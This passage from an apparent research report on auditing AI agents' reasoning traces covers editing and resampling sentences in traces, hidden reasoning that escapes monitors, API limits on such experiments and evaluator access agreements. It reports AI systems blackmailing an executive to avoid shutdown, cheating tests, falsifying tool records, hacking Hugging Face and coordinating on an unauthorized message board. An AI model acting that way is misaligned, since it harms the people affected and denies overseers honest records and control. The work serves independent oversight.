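where A is 1 if the model responds correctly to the change, C is 1 if it answered the original correctly, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. Selection does no harm if A and C are unrelated. They were related here partly because tasks with fewer operations were easier in both versions, which accounted for about 43% of the gap. Three other models below perfect accuracy also had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6 points, although two of those could be due to chance. Pan and Pan recommend using every trace whenever the investigator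 can measure the response in all of them.

Safety investigations face a similar problem because they usually begin with bad outcomes. An auditor who examines only runs in which the agent disabled the test learns only what mattered in those runs. The same sentence might also have appeared in runs where the agent repaired the code, and the agent might have ignored it. To learn how the agent generally behaves, the auditor also needs traces from ordinary runs.

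Most of these experiments also run each version of a question once and average over many questions. This can show whether a model generally depends on its traces. Investigating a single incident requires many runs from the same point in the same trace, the method Macar and colleagues used in *Thought Branches*.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested four open models in the blackmail scenario described earlier, in which an AI assistant at a fictional firm learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They collected 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail, and reran the model 100 times from each sentence in those traces. They also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or another option, to see whether these could deter the models from blackmail, or from exposing wrongdoing in a related whistleblowing scenario.

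The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, taken from the same model's traces in other runs, or resampled. For resampling, the model wrote many possible continuations at the chosen point, and the researchers kept those that expressed the intended thought. The first three kinds of sentence had effects close to zero on average, and the direction varied. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

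Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the inserted text fits the surrounding reasoning. A handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" may have no connection with the thought before it. In one of their examples, the model went on discussing who held the keycard to the server room. In the blackmail scenario, models ignored 24.5% of handwritten insertions but only 11.4% of resampled ones. The share that immediately changed the model's plan was almost the same, at 64.7% for handwritten insertions and 67.4% for resampled ones. Much of the difference must therefore have arisen later, which is consistent with their view that models quickly overwrite text that doesn't belong.

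A resampled sentence doesn't influence the model more just because the model wrote it. If an auditor typed the same words in the same place, the model would receive the same text and have the same chance of each continuation. Resampling helps because it produces sentences that suit the situation, but those sentences may also say more. Both "I'm not sure" and "Threatening Kyle could backfire, so perhaps I should write to the board" express doubt, but the second also proposes another plan. Some of resampling's larger effect could come from such additions, so an auditor should read the resampled sentences and not rely only on a program that measures their similarity to a target.

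The objection that edited text is unnatural therefore applies mainly to handwritten edits, and most strongly when they have no effect. In the billing case, if a crude insertion fails to change the agent's behaviour, that is only weak evidence about the original sentence. Filters can make corruptions less conspicuous. Ye and colleagues kept a corrupted step, such as "15 × 2 = 32" in place of "15 × 2 = 30", only if its length was within two tokens of the original and the new text was not much less likely under the model. Resampling produces more natural text, but it can supply only thoughts that the model sometimes generates. If the agent calls the test unreliable in 999 of 1,000 continuations, the auditor will have few natural alternatives and may learn more by changing the context.

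### When a deleted thought returns

Macar and colleagues measure how strongly a deleted idea tends to reappear, which they call *resilience*. They resample from the deleted sentence's position and search the new continuation for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that later point, repeating until no close match appears. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears.

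Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Macar and colleagues then compared outcomes using only runs in which an idea was absent from the whole remaining trace. Every kind of sentence had seemed about equally important before, but now sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to threaten the executive by email, seemed more important than the rest.

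The effect is expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Sentences about survival had divergences of only about 0.001 to 0.003. When an outcome has two possibilities, each with a probability near 50%, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a change of about 4 percentage points.

Resilience and influence are separate properties. In the billing case, the failing test might lead the agent to repeatedly state that the test is unreliable. That statement would have high resilience, although the instruction to get the tests passing determines what the agent does. A sentence that never returns could still have determined the agent's behavior in the one run where it appeared.

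Restricting the comparison to runs where the idea doesn't return introduces selection bias. Suppose that, after the auditor removes the sentence, the agent sometimes checks the test's history. When it finds past failures, it calls the test unreliable again and skips it. If the auditor discards those runs, the agent will have found the test sound in a larger share of the remaining ones, and the sentence will appear more influential than it was. Resampling from the point where the idea returns, instead of discarding the run, keeps the text that led up to it and should reduce this bias. The auditor can also report the result for all edited runs, which measures the effect of removing the sentence at one point. The restricted result is an attempt to measure the effect of the idea.

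Some influences are spread across so many sentences that no single edit reveals them. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each one, a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved longer and longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint and ran the model 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences, with no single sentence responsible.

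The hint biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint. An instruction to get the tests passing could similarly bias the billing agent's whole trace towards skipping the test. Replacing one sentence would then have little effect on the decision, even though the instruction influenced it through the trace as a whole.

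### How many reruns an auditor needs

Suppose that the billing agent disables the test in 40 of 100 reruns with the sentence present, and in 34 of 100 with its content absent. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is

0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 100) = 0.06 ± 0.13

or about −7 to +19 points. The result is compatible with a sentence that makes the agent considerably more likely to disable the test, with one that does nothing, and with one that makes the agent slightly more careful. It would be wrong to report either that the sentence caused the decision or that it was idle.

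The number of reruns needed to detect a difference of this size can be worked out in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 0.06² ≈ 1,000

reruns. If the rates remained 40% and 34%, the interval would then shrink to about 2 to 10 points. Detecting a much larger effect is cheap by comparison. If the rate fell from 40% to 10% without the sentence, about 30 reruns per group would be enough.

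The number of times an auditor can run the agent therefore matters, as well as the kind of access. An auditor who may edit traces but can run the agent only 200 times can identify a sentence that dominates the decision, but will probably miss one that merely contributes to it. The number of reruns needed also grows with the number of sentences being tested. Testing every sentence in a 50-sentence trace takes 5,000 reruns at 100 per sentence, or 50,000 at 1,000 per sentence. If a removed idea returns in half of the edited runs, the auditor needs twice as many edited runs to get the same number without it. Besides generating text, each rerun of a coding agent may require many tool calls and a fresh copy of the software. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computing required as the main limitation of their method, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring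 an agent as it works.

Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. If none of the 50 sentences had any effect, tests at the 5% level would still flag two or three on average. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the suspect sentence before running the experiment, or by finding candidates with a small number of reruns and testing them on a fresh set.

### Whether models notice

A model that noticed an edit might behave differently because it suspected a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models noticed edits to their reasoning on questions from science, mathematics and other subjects. They changed half of the traces, told the models that their reasoning might have been altered, and asked whether it had been. The models were generally only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected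 from guessing. They often failed to notice even when the second half of the trace was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

Models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's trace as to their own, which suggests that they look for oddities in the reasoning rather than recognise their own style. On one benchmark, Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace had been changed and asked them where. The models located paraphrased or deleted steps in fewer than 10% of cases, but found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model. The agent is therefore unlikely to report tampering if an auditor replaces the sentence about the test with something equally relevant.

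These results depend on what the models said. A model could react to an odd sentence by becoming more cautious without reporting that anything was wrong. A placebo edit would help reveal this. The study also leaves out the closed models that Napa and colleagues think are most likely to detect changes, because the developers of those models don't let customers supply the start of a trace. The developers could run the same test, and an auditor who gains permission to edit a closed model's reasoning should run it before relying on other results.

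### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Editing a trace can't directly change computation that the model never writes down. A model can do some of its reasoning in the many layers of calculation that produce each token. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, measured how much by giving models mathematics problems and preventing them from writing out their work. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model AISI had tested solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

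AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the ability to reason without visible text as one of several properties that are weakening oversight. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than the institute expected. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without visible text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text in general, and that some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. If so, the ability will probably keep growing as developers build stronger models, even if nobody intends it.

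Deciding to skip a failing test surely takes less work than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a current agent could plausibly make that decision before writing a word about it. But the agent may still have relied on what it wrote, even if it could have managed without it. Intervention is one of the few ways to find out. If replacing the sentence changes the outcome, the sentence mattered, however much hidden computation took place around it. If nothing changes, the auditor has learned that the agent didn't need those words at that point, but the agent may still have acted on a belief that the test was unreliable, held in its internal states independently of the sentence. Macar and colleagues likewise don't take their own result as proof that self-preservation played no part in the blackmail.

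Changing the context avoids part of this difficulty, because new evidence can affect hidden computation as well as the trace. Suppose the auditor adds the log of the test's failures and lets the agent write a new trace, and the share of runs that disable the test falls from 40% to 15%. The auditor then keeps the log but restores the agent's original trace up to and including the sentence about the test. If the share now falls only to 35%, most of the log's effect depended on letting the agent write different reasoning. If it falls to 15% again, the log changed the decision despite the old reasoning, and the sentence had little influence on the agent.

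Macar and colleagues used the same logic when they moved reasoning from a prompt with a hint into one without the hint. The experiment requires placing genuine reasoning in a context that didn't produce it, which a prefix check rejects.

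## Which experiments remain possible through a public API

An auditor could take these checks to mean that protecting traces makes outside audits of them impossible:

1. Testing whether part of a trace caused an action requires an intervention.
2. An intervention requires write access to the trace or its context.
3. Public interfaces refuse that access.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot test causal claims about the traces of hosted models.

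The conclusion is too strong, mainly because customers still write much of the context. With the newest Claude models, however, an outsider using the public interface cannot test whether a particular sentence in the trace mattered.

### Reading many traces instead of editing one

There is an exception to the rule that causal questions need an intervention. A model picks each token partly at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text before it. Suppose the auditor runs the billing agent 1,000 times from the same history. In 300 runs the trace opens with "This test is unreliable", and in 200 it opens with "I should find out why this test fails". Only chance decided which opening a run received, so a difference in how often the two groups disable the test estimates a causal effect, just as if the auditor had inserted the sentences. In the earlier notation,

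P(Y = 1 | c, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖ) = P(Y = 1 | c, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, do(sₖ))

provided that every run in the comparison has the same context c and the same earlier steps.

That condition is hard to meet beyond the opening of a trace, because two traces from the same prompt soon diverge. If their earlier steps differ, those steps may have caused both the sentence and the skipped test. The auditor also needs many raw traces. A developer could give auditors some causal evidence just by letting them read traces in bulk, but the public interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return only summaries, which don't give the exact earlier steps the comparison needs.

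### What each interface allows

The table covers Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra as of 25 November 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's rules on hidden reasoning come from its guide for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Different rules may apply to newer models from OpenAI or Google. "Unclear" means that neither permission nor a ban has been confirmed.

| Experiment | Claude | OpenAI | Google |
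|---|---|---|---|
| Read the raw trace | No, summary only | No, summary only | No, summary only |
| Edit a sentence in the trace | No | No | No |
| Write the start of the model's turn (prefill) | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Change the context before a sealed block | Error, or loss of the affected reasoning | No documented prefix check | Unclear |
| Drop a whole sealed block | Yes, if every later block goes too | OpenAI advises against it | Error for tool calls in the current turn, unless a placeholder replaces the signature |
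| Turn thinking off | No | No | No |
| Change sampling settings | No | Not while the model reasons | Unclear |
| Force a tool call | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rerun from an unchanged history | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sampling settings control how a model picks among likely tokens. Lowering the temperature makes it favour the most probable ones, and a top_p of 0.99 limits it to the most probable tokens that together account for 99% of the probability. Fable 5.2 accepts only the default values. In the interface version that Anthropic's *Release notes* date to 21 October 2026, a request to any Claude model fails if it includes these settings at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature and top_p whenever the model reasons.

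These limits hinder an auditor only slightly, because the default settings produce the behaviour that ordinary customers get. A bigger problem is that OpenAI does not return token probabilities while a model reasons, because measures like the one in *LIFT* depend on those probabilities.

An auditor could turn thinking off to see what the agent does when it cannot write a trace first. If the agent disabled the test just as often, it would not need written reasoning to make that choice, although it might still have relied on its reasoning in the original run. This experiment isn't possible on Fable 5.2, which always thinks. OpenAI lets customers turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google Cloud doesn't allow it on Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Several smaller Gemini 3 models have a minimal setting, which Google Cloud describes as close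 to zero thinking, but customers must return the sealed signatures even at that setting.

Forcing a tool call has a similar effect on Claude. Anthropic says that in models that allow this, the reply starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning block. Fable 5.2 rejects such requests. With a model that accepts them, the auditor could require the agent to call some tool immediately and see whether it edits the test or the billing code. OpenRouter explains that a model forced to call a tool works through the problem in the tool's arguments, so this experiment would not remove all written reasoning.

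### What an outsider can still test on Claude

We infer from Anthropic's documentation, which is written for software developers rather than auditors, that the experiments below are possible. In the billing case, the agent reasons and runs the tests, reads the results, reasons again and disables one test, then reasons a third time and reports success.

The simplest experiment is to start a new run with a different prompt. A new run starts with no sealed blocks, so the prefix check has nothing to compare. The auditor can replace "get the tests passing" with "find out why this test fails" and compare how often the agent skips the test. This measures the effect of the instruction, including any effect it has by changing the reasoning trace.

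The auditor can also cut the conversation just after the test results and send that history many times. The first reasoning block still follows the same prompt, so it passes the check. The model then writes new reasoning and a new action each time, which shows whether the skip was a rare or usual outcome from that point.

Before sending the cut history, the auditor can replace the test results. The agent wrote the only remaining reasoning block before it received those results, so the change does not affect the block's prefix. A developer would struggle to forbid this, because the customer runs the tools and the server cannot check what they returned. OpenAI's May 2025 guide makes the same kind of substitution. One version of its program fetches the temperature in Paris, and the model outputs 16.3°C. Another sends back encrypted reasoning with an invented result of 20, and the model outputs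 about 20°C. Google's sample code also supplies an invented temperature, with the signature attached.

This allows half of the earlier experiment with the test log. The auditor can add the log and let the agent reason afresh, but cannot then restore the agent's old reasoning to see how much of the log's effect depended on the new reasoning.

An auditor who wants to introduce a new thought can add it as a message at the end of the history. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends appending instructions because this leaves earlier turns unchanged. On GPT-6, customers can also send new instructions while the model is still working. A message such as "Skipping the test would hide the fault" might stop the agent from skipping it. But the model reads the message as an instruction from the customer and may obey it for that reason, so the result is weak evidence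 of what would happen if the agent had the same thought itself.

Finally, the auditor can remove whole blocks of reasoning from the end of the history. Customers must normally return reasoning during a task with tools, but after a failed prefix check, Anthropic instructs them to remove the rejected reasoning block and every later one, leaving the visible text and tool calls in place. The server should therefore accept a history without its most recent reasoning.

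That makes it possible to test whether the reasoning before the edit affected the agent's final report. Both groups of reruns start just after the agent disabled the test, but only one includes the reasoning that led to the edit. If the agent admits to skipping the test in 10% of runs with that reasoning and 40% without it, something in the block made it less candid, though the auditor can't tell which sentence was responsible. Some of the difference might come from removing reasoning at all, whatever its content. The auditor can't check this by substituting a paraphrase as a control, since nobody outside Anthropic can paraphrase a sealed block.

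The same comparison cannot show whether the reasoning caused the edit, because the agent produced both in a single response. To test that, the auditor would have to keep the reasoning, remove the edit and ask the model to continue. The conversation would then end with an unfinished model turn, which amounts to a prefill, and Anthropic rejects prefills on all Claude models from version 4.6 onwards. Resampling from the middle of a block fails for the same reason, and also because the auditor cannot cut an encrypted trace at a chosen sentence.

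### Running the experiments in practice

If an auditor replays a company's transcript from an account that isn't linked to the company's, the server drops Fable 5.2's reasoning without returning an error, so the auditor may wrongly think the rerun included it. The reply can list the dropped blocks, and the auditor should check that list on every run. Working inside the company's own account is safest.

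Cost is a smaller obstacle. Suppose each rerun sends 50,000 tokens of history and the model writes 5,000 more. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so one rerun costs about $0.60. The 2,000 reruns needed to detect a drop from 40% to 34% would cost about $1,200 if each run could be scored from the agent's next response alone. Following every run to the end of a long task could cost many times more.

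Thousands of nearly identical requests might also look like distillation. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect distillation campaigns, and if it mistakenly restricted the auditor's account, it could also withhold the reasoning blocks the auditor needs. An auditor would be wise to tell the developer about the experiment first, but that makes a surprise audit harder.

### Older Claude models

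The limits are looser on some of Anthropic's smaller and older models. In the table, "effort" is a setting for how much work Claude puts into a response.

| Experiment | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | No | No | No | With thinking off |
| Turn thinking off | No | At high effort or below | At high effort or below | Yes |
| Force a tool call | No | Yes | Yes | With thinking off |
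| Keep the reasoning after changing earlier context | No | On accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The last row is partly an inference, since Anthropic does not list Opus 5 or Opus 4.5 among the models that run the prefix check. On Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, an auditor with an account from before the August cut-off can change the test results and still show the model the reasoning it wrote after seeing the original results. This restores the missing half of the test-log experiment, but only for whole blocks.

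Anthropic closed this route on its newest models because a customer could edit the conversation before a reasoning block and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. An auditor who changes a test result and a distiller who inserts a request to print the trace both edit that conversation, so the server could tell them apart only by judging the purpose of the edit.

With Opus 4.5, an auditor can come closer to a sentence-level edit by turning thinking off and asking the model to reason in its visible answer. The auditor then rewrites a sentence of that reasoning and has the model continue from the altered text. A model may reason differently when it writes for a reader, so the result applies to its visible reasoning but may not apply to its hidden trace.

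Auditors who turn thinking off should do so for a whole turn. If they turn it off partway through a task with tools, Anthropic also strips the reasoning the model has already written in that turn. The auditor would then be measuring the combined effect of losing the old reasoning and having no new reasoning.

Fewer models now allow these experiments. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also accepts prefills with thinking off, for retirement on 30 November 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed customers its full trace, no longer appears among the models in Anthropic's guide to thinking. An experiment on an older model would also give a company whose agent runs on Fable 5.2 only indirect evidence, since the two models may behave differently.

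### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit its trace freely. OpenAI says the raw reasoning of gpt-oss is meant for "analysis and safety research" by those who deploy the model, and it asks them to accept earlier reasoning back as ordinary text. While gpt-oss is using tools, the software must keep all the reasoning written since the last final answer, then drop it once the model gives a new final answer. Otherwise, an experiment tests the model under conditions it would not normally encounter.

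A single model is enough to disprove a general claim. If gpt-oss often writes a justification that has no effect on its action, a model's written justification is not always a cause of what it does. An experiment on gpt-oss can also show that a method works, for example that the auditor's program correctly detects disabled tests.

A result from another model is much weaker evidence about why Fable 5.2 disabled a particular test, because models differ in how much they depend on their reasoning traces, even on the same task. This applies even to models from the same developer, which can differ in size, design and training.

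The auditor can strengthen the comparison by running the permitted experiments on both models. Suppose adding the log lowers the rate of disabled tests from 40% to 15% on Fable 5.2 and from 45% to 18% on gpt-oss, and both models respond similarly to a changed instruction. This makes it more plausible that they also respond similarly to the sentence. If the log had no effect on gpt-oss, the auditor would have good reason not to apply the gpt-oss results to Fable 5.2.

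Even if an open model and the hosted model respond to evidence in the same way, they could rely on their written reasoning to different degrees. Repeating the sentence-level experiment on several unrelated open models would help, especially if the result held across different sizes and kinds of training. Auditors could then reasonably report that sentences of this kind usually matter, or usually don't, in similar models facing this task, but they should not estimate how much the sentence matters in the hosted model.

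Feeding the hosted agent's visible history to gpt-oss would show the auditor what gpt-oss does after another model's actions, with the original reasoning missing or replaced by a summary. That can suggest explanations to test on the hosted model, such as a misleading line in the test results, but it does not recreate the hosted model's decision.

### Lost studies and exemptions

Napa and colleagues reported that these limits kept them from including closed models in their study of whether models notice edited reasoning.

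Many of the intervention studies described earlier used open models, but API limits may not be the reason. Open models also make it cheaper to rerun a trace many times and easier for other researchers to repeat the work. We don't know how many studies the limits prevented, because studies that nobody attempted are hard to count.

Developers have made some exceptions for reading traces. For the Claude 4 models, AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers who wanted the full reasoning output to contact their account team. It did not say who would qualify or mention any right to send back an altered trace. OpenAI offers easier access, but only to summaries, and may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can see them for the latest models.

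Anthropic's help-centre article on preserved thinking lists no exemption for researchers. The substitutes it offers for legitimate edits do not let an auditor test genuine reasoning against different evidence. An outsider who needs to do this on Fable 5.2 therefore has to negotiate with Anthropic, as some evaluators have for other kinds of access.

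## What evaluation agreements have let outsiders do

Developers have let some outside evaluators read raw traces and run unreleased models, but have rarely let them change a trace and rerun the model from that point. The clearest exception is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI co-authored the study, so it was not an independent audit.

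The table lists an evaluator's powers separately from who could block publication. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research is an AI safety research group. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that does work similar to that of Britain's AISI. "Not stated" means that the published terms don't mention a power, and "unclear" means that there is no confirmation either way.

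| Arrangement | Read raw traces | Run the model | Edit context or trace | Inspect internals | Who could block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026) | Yes | Yes | Own prompts; traces unclear | Unclear | Nobody, but companies could redact or withdraw |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | Own prompts; traces not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
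| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Unclear | Yes | Own prompts; traces unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic (August to October 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident (August 2026) | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model | Not for the main model; not stated for Sol | Not for the main model; not stated for Sol | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
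| Apollo with OpenAI (2025) | Yes | Yes | Apparently both | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI, replay of its own incident (October 2026) | Unclear | Yes | Context yes; traces unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| CAISI, agreements of August 2024 | Unclear | Yes | Own prompts; traces unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Most of these evaluators could choose the prompt, as any customer can, and so change the context at the start of a run. Editing the middle of a trace requires separate permission.

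### METR's agreements with developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw traces, and to non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust.

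The companies had no right to approve the public report. They could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and left.

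For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR API access to the model and its raw reasoning traces. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when runs in which the model exploited faults in the test or broke the task's rules counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

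METR suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. An evaluator with the access OpenAI gave METR can test this. Testing whether a particular thought leads to cheating would also require editing the model's reasoning traces, and METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not mention permission to do so.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, a condition METR had also accepted for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The earlier pilot with four companies did not include this condition. An evaluator's terms seem to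 depend on the project, even with the same developer, and do not improve steadily over time.

Less is known about the September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists it as a partnership, which means Anthropic cooperated. The label doesn't show whether METR could read raw traces or publish freely.

METR did its other work with Anthropic that autumn under at least two sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report it reviewed. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

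Another METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an online news report, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

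Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. "Employee-like access" might include raw traces and the ability to run models, but the phrase alone doesn't establish either. The team was studying the pace of research, so it may never have needed to edit a trace.

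Anthropic had no veto over publication of the risk analysis, according to the article's headline, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that it could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

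METR could still add information by reading private documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

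METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this conclusion even though Anthropic had the power to redact evidence.

### Apollo Research and the government institutes

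Apollo's joint study with OpenAI came closest to the experiment the billing auditor needs. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined a way of training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The models' raw traces often mentioned that the situation might be a test, so they could have been behaving well because they expected scrutiny.

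The team reports causal evidence that a model's awareness of being tested reduces covert behaviour and that unawareness increases it. It apparently obtained this evidence by changing statements about being tested in the model's reasoning. OpenAI can therefore give outsiders this kind of access to a closed model. It is unclear whether it would do so for an investigator it had not chosen as a research partner.

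Some of AISI's results imply that it had more control over the model than ordinary customers have. It tested GPT-6 Astra without visible reasoning, although customers cannot turn that model's reasoning off. Either OpenAI gave AISI an extra setting, or AISI suppressed the reasoning in some other way.

In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after their public release. CAISI can run its own tests on these models, but the right to test a model does not automatically include the right to see its raw reasoning, let alone alter it.

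### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

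They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misconduct?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published an outline of how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The agreed scope left out some of the outline's topics, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things under different circumstances. Reruns are the natural way to answer the second question, so the scope excluded one of the main uses of an intervention before anyone discussed access.

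#### Checking whether the records were complete

OpenAI and the investigators initially planned two days of work. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each containing an agent's actions and raw reasoning, and later received about 200 more. They also received the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. This gave them a second record to check the transcripts against.

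During a second visit, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, it would have relied on less than a third of the relevant activity.

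OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied almost 1,200 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. With one message in 100 unattributed, the true share could be as low as about 95%, but the expanded set of transcripts was clearly far more complete than the original. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches, so the investigators estimated that they captured a little over 90% of the activity.

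This method compares two records that both came from OpenAI, so it would miss anything absent from both. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction. They also relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript. OpenAI collected the message board on 20 July. Some agents could probably have altered it by then, though the investigators think it unlikely that any did. If OpenAI had published commitments to the records as the agents worked, the investigators would have had to take less on trust.

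At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of tool use. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A separate search found no agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the program they thought would grade them.

False tool records undermine an account of what happened more than they undermine an intervention. According to Wijk and colleagues, the falsification did not let agents see any output missing from the transcript. An auditor who reran the model from a point in such a transcript would therefore still give it the text it had read before its decision, even if some of that text was false. The auditor could draw conclusions about the decision but would need other evidence, such as Hugging Face's own logs, to establish what the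 agent did.

#### A model nobody could query

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The investigators could not query this model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

This barrier differs from the checks that protect traces against distillation. OpenAI had a good reason for it, since agents running on the model had just attacked another company, but it also made the most direct evidence about the agents' decisions unavailable. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model rather than deleted it, so it might still be possible to run the experiments on isolated computers.

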